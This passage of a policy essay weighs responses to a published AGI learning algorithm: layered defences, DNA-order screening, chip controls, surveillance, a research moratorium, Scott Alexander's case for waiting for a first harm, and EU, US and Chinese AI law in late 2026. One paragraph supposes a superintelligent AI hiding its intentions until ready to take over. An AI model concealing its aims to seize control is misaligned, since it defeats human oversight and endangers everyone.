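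Several moderate measures can together give strong protection. If avoidance prevented half of all attempts, defence stopped 80% of the rest and remedies halved the damage from those that succeeded, the remaining harm would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5% of what it would otherwise have been. But the three could fail together, for example if an attack that got past the defences also destroyed the backups.

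Adaptation can still work when training needs only one chip, because defenders don't need to know who the owners are or how many chips they have. But defences have to stop a larger share of attacks, because there are more attackers. A defence that stops 99% of attacks still lets through about ten in every thousand.

Besides masks and cleaner indoor air, biology has other general defences. Health authorities can test sewage for unfamiliar pathogens, and companies that make DNA to order can check the order and the customer. Checking orders is especially useful against an AGI on a home computer, because the owner still has to deal with somebody in the physical world. All suppliers would have to check, since an attacker needs only one that doesn't.

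### Non-proliferation, surveillance and a moratorium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and hostile states, much as governments control nuclear materials. Governments would track advanced chips and keep them from smugglers, companies would protect weights and research secrets from theft, and developers would build safeguards into their systems. The paper combines these measures with a plan for states to deter one another by threatening sabotage.

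Publishing the algorithm removes most of the second part, and owners who train their own systems can leave out the third, so only control of the chips remains. Comparing the chips to uranium is reasonable if an AGI needs 100,000 advanced ones, because they are expensive, hard to make and easy to find once switched on. If an AGI needs only a gaming card, the situation is closer to the bomb in Alexander's parable, which anyone could build from Model T parts.

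In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while computers analysed the recordings and alerted officers to anything suspicious. He thought that a world with sufficiently dangerous and easy-to-use technologies might need something like this, though he did not recommend building it at once. An AGI could analyse the recordings cheaply.

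This monitoring would do enormous harm to liberty even if the officers were honest. If a government monitored 100 million owners of capable computers and wrongly accused one in 10,000 each year, it would accuse 10,000 innocent people annually. A dishonest government could use the same recordings against journalists and opponents, and would have the kind of power that supporters of open release hope to prevent. The monitoring would also have to cover nearly every country, because an owner can attack from anywhere with an internet connection.

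A moratorium would try to stop AGI development before anyone had an algorithm to publish. In 2025 MIRI researchers proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs, track chips, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. The agreement needs the research ban because an efficient algorithm would make the limits on training runs useless. Few other proposals directly address the discovery of such an algorithm. Inspectors can count chips from outside, but they would have to read researchers' notes and messages to enforce the research ban.

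Enforcement could also lead to war. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. If the data centre belonged to a nuclear-armed state, the strike could start the kind of catastrophe the moratorium was meant to prevent. Air strikes would not stop a one-chip algorithm once it had spread, because its users would not need a data centre.

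### Waiting for the first serious harm

Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that people worried about AI should not use their political influence to restrict open-weight models yet. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters and often overreacts once one has begun. After 11 September 2001 and Covid, governments did things that voters would never have accepted in advance. He concludes that demanding early action is worth the effort only when waiting for the first harm would be too late.

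He thinks criminal hacking does not meet that condition. He expects it to cause billions of dollars in damage, followed by lawsuits and then a ban, long before hackers could make the internet unusable. Alternatively, defenders with their own open models might win, though that would surprise him. Since supporters of open weights are strong and sincere, he thinks fighting them now would fail and use up goodwill that his side needs elsewhere. He also thinks they are partly right, because open weights could let people own their AI instead of depending on a few companies.

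He is more worried about biological attacks but reaches the same conclusion. In Wikipedia's list of such attacks by non-state groups, the median death toll is zero, and the best-known agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't spread from person to person. AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects that someone will use AI to kill two people instead of one, and that the government will react at once.

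Alexander makes an exception for superintelligent AI that tries to take over, which he wants people to prepare for in advance. Such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor, and would be less likely than Japan to misjudge when to attack. There might be no small first attack, and the necessary alignment research could take years.

He also raises the best objection to his view of biological attacks. Attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt one between the time AI makes attackers twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective. If attempts occur at random at a rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). The three well-known attackers since 1984 give a rate of about 0.07 a year. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times takes about nine doublings, or three years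 if each takes four months.

| Attempts a year | Chance of no warning in three years | In one year | In one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 81% | 93% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 50% | 94% |
| 7 | Almost none | 0.1% | 56% |

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone will alarm people enough. The table supports his first point if progress takes years. If attempts were ten times as frequent as in the past, there would probably be a warning within three years. But if somebody published a working AGI algorithm, the interval could shrink to weeks, and even a hundredfold increase in attempts might bring no warning.

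His second reply is stronger, since criminals attack computers every day. But a warning helps only if the government can still act on it. With open-weight models, it can stop the release of the next, more dangerous model while existing ones gradually fall behind. A ban passed after an AGI algorithm was published would come too late to stop the dangerous release. The government could still restrict chips if training needed a data centre, but if one chip were enough, only defences and surveillance would be left. Alexander ends by distinguishing today's open models from the leaked algorithms he feared in 2015, so his argument for waiting doesn't extend to those algorithms.

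### The law in December 2026

The EU has the strictest rules for open models. Its AI Act spares developers of free and open-source models some paperwork, unless the model poses a *systemic risk*. The law presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities. Developers of such models, open or closed, must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would not remove copies on other people's machines.

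These duties fall on companies that put models on the European market. Someone who publishes only a learning procedure has no trained model to test or recall. Someone who used the procedure to train an AGI and offered it to others in Europe could have duties under the Act, but a malicious owner would probably not offer it openly or comply with the Act.

American federal policy on AI is mostly voluntary. The June executive order created a framework in which developers may let the government test their most capable models for hacking ability. It expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of a model's development or distribution. Even the voluntary review reportedly exempts American companies' open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Yet ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's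 closed models. The states have their own laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. An executive order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws but did not itself cancel any (Mondaq, 2026, *March 2026*).

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that senators were drafting a bill to make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and to let the government block unsafe models. The bill would cover only the most capable models, and the senators had not published its text. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would let the government ask a federal judge to halt a model if the government could foresee that the model might soon cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more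 than 50 people. Under the framework behind the draft, the rules would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A student who discovered an efficient algorithm would meet none of these criteria.

Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, which may require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. They also report that House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. These proposals may change after the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, take over in January 2027. Other House members want to encourage open models. A bill that advanced in September would promote American ones and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge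 in open-source AI* (2026)).

American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can work together against theft and distillation. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes giving this protection to companies that promise to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators have checked the risks. The think tank admits that few models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' own secrets. The promise covers weights but not training methods, so a company could keep an AGI algorithm secret and still qualify. Working with rivals against theft might also help it protect that secret.

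China comes closest to regulating algorithms themselves. In 2020, after President Trump threatened a TikTok ban to force the sale of the app's American business, China added algorithms to its list of restricted exports (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)). The current list still includes technology for personalised recommendations (Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026)), and a company needs a licence before providing it to anyone abroad.

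On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 23 more AI technologies to its export controls. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code, architecture or training methods of a model that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks among the world's top ten on some measure. ChinaTalk notes that training efficiency is one of the possible measures, so the draft could cover an AGI algorithm that needed only a few chips. But the ranking depends on public evaluations, so an algorithm that nobody outside the company knew about would not be ranked.

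The draft also makes large allowances for openness. It exempts AI technologies already made public through open-source release or academic papers (Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026). For new open-source releases, the commerce ministry promises automatic licences that let an export proceed as soon as the company registers it (Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi had called for people to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI in the same speech (The Wire China).

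The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) stressed on 17 November that the new restrictions and exemptions were still proposals. However, the duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect at once. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases within a week, according to a state media account in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Registration gives the government a chance to notice a release before it happens, which could matter more than the licence if officials understood what was being released.

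None of these AI laws clearly forbids a private person in Europe or America from publishing a learning algorithm. American export rules generally stop applying to unclassified software and technology once they are freely available to the public. Patent law lets the US government order an inventor to keep an invention secret, but only if the inventor has applied for a patent. A general ban on publication would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 protects computer source code.

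Nuclear weapons show how far American law can go in restricting the publication of technical information. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It relied on a law that treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret even when a private person works it out. The government dropped the case after six months, when a newspaper printed much of the same information. Congress has passed no such law for AI.
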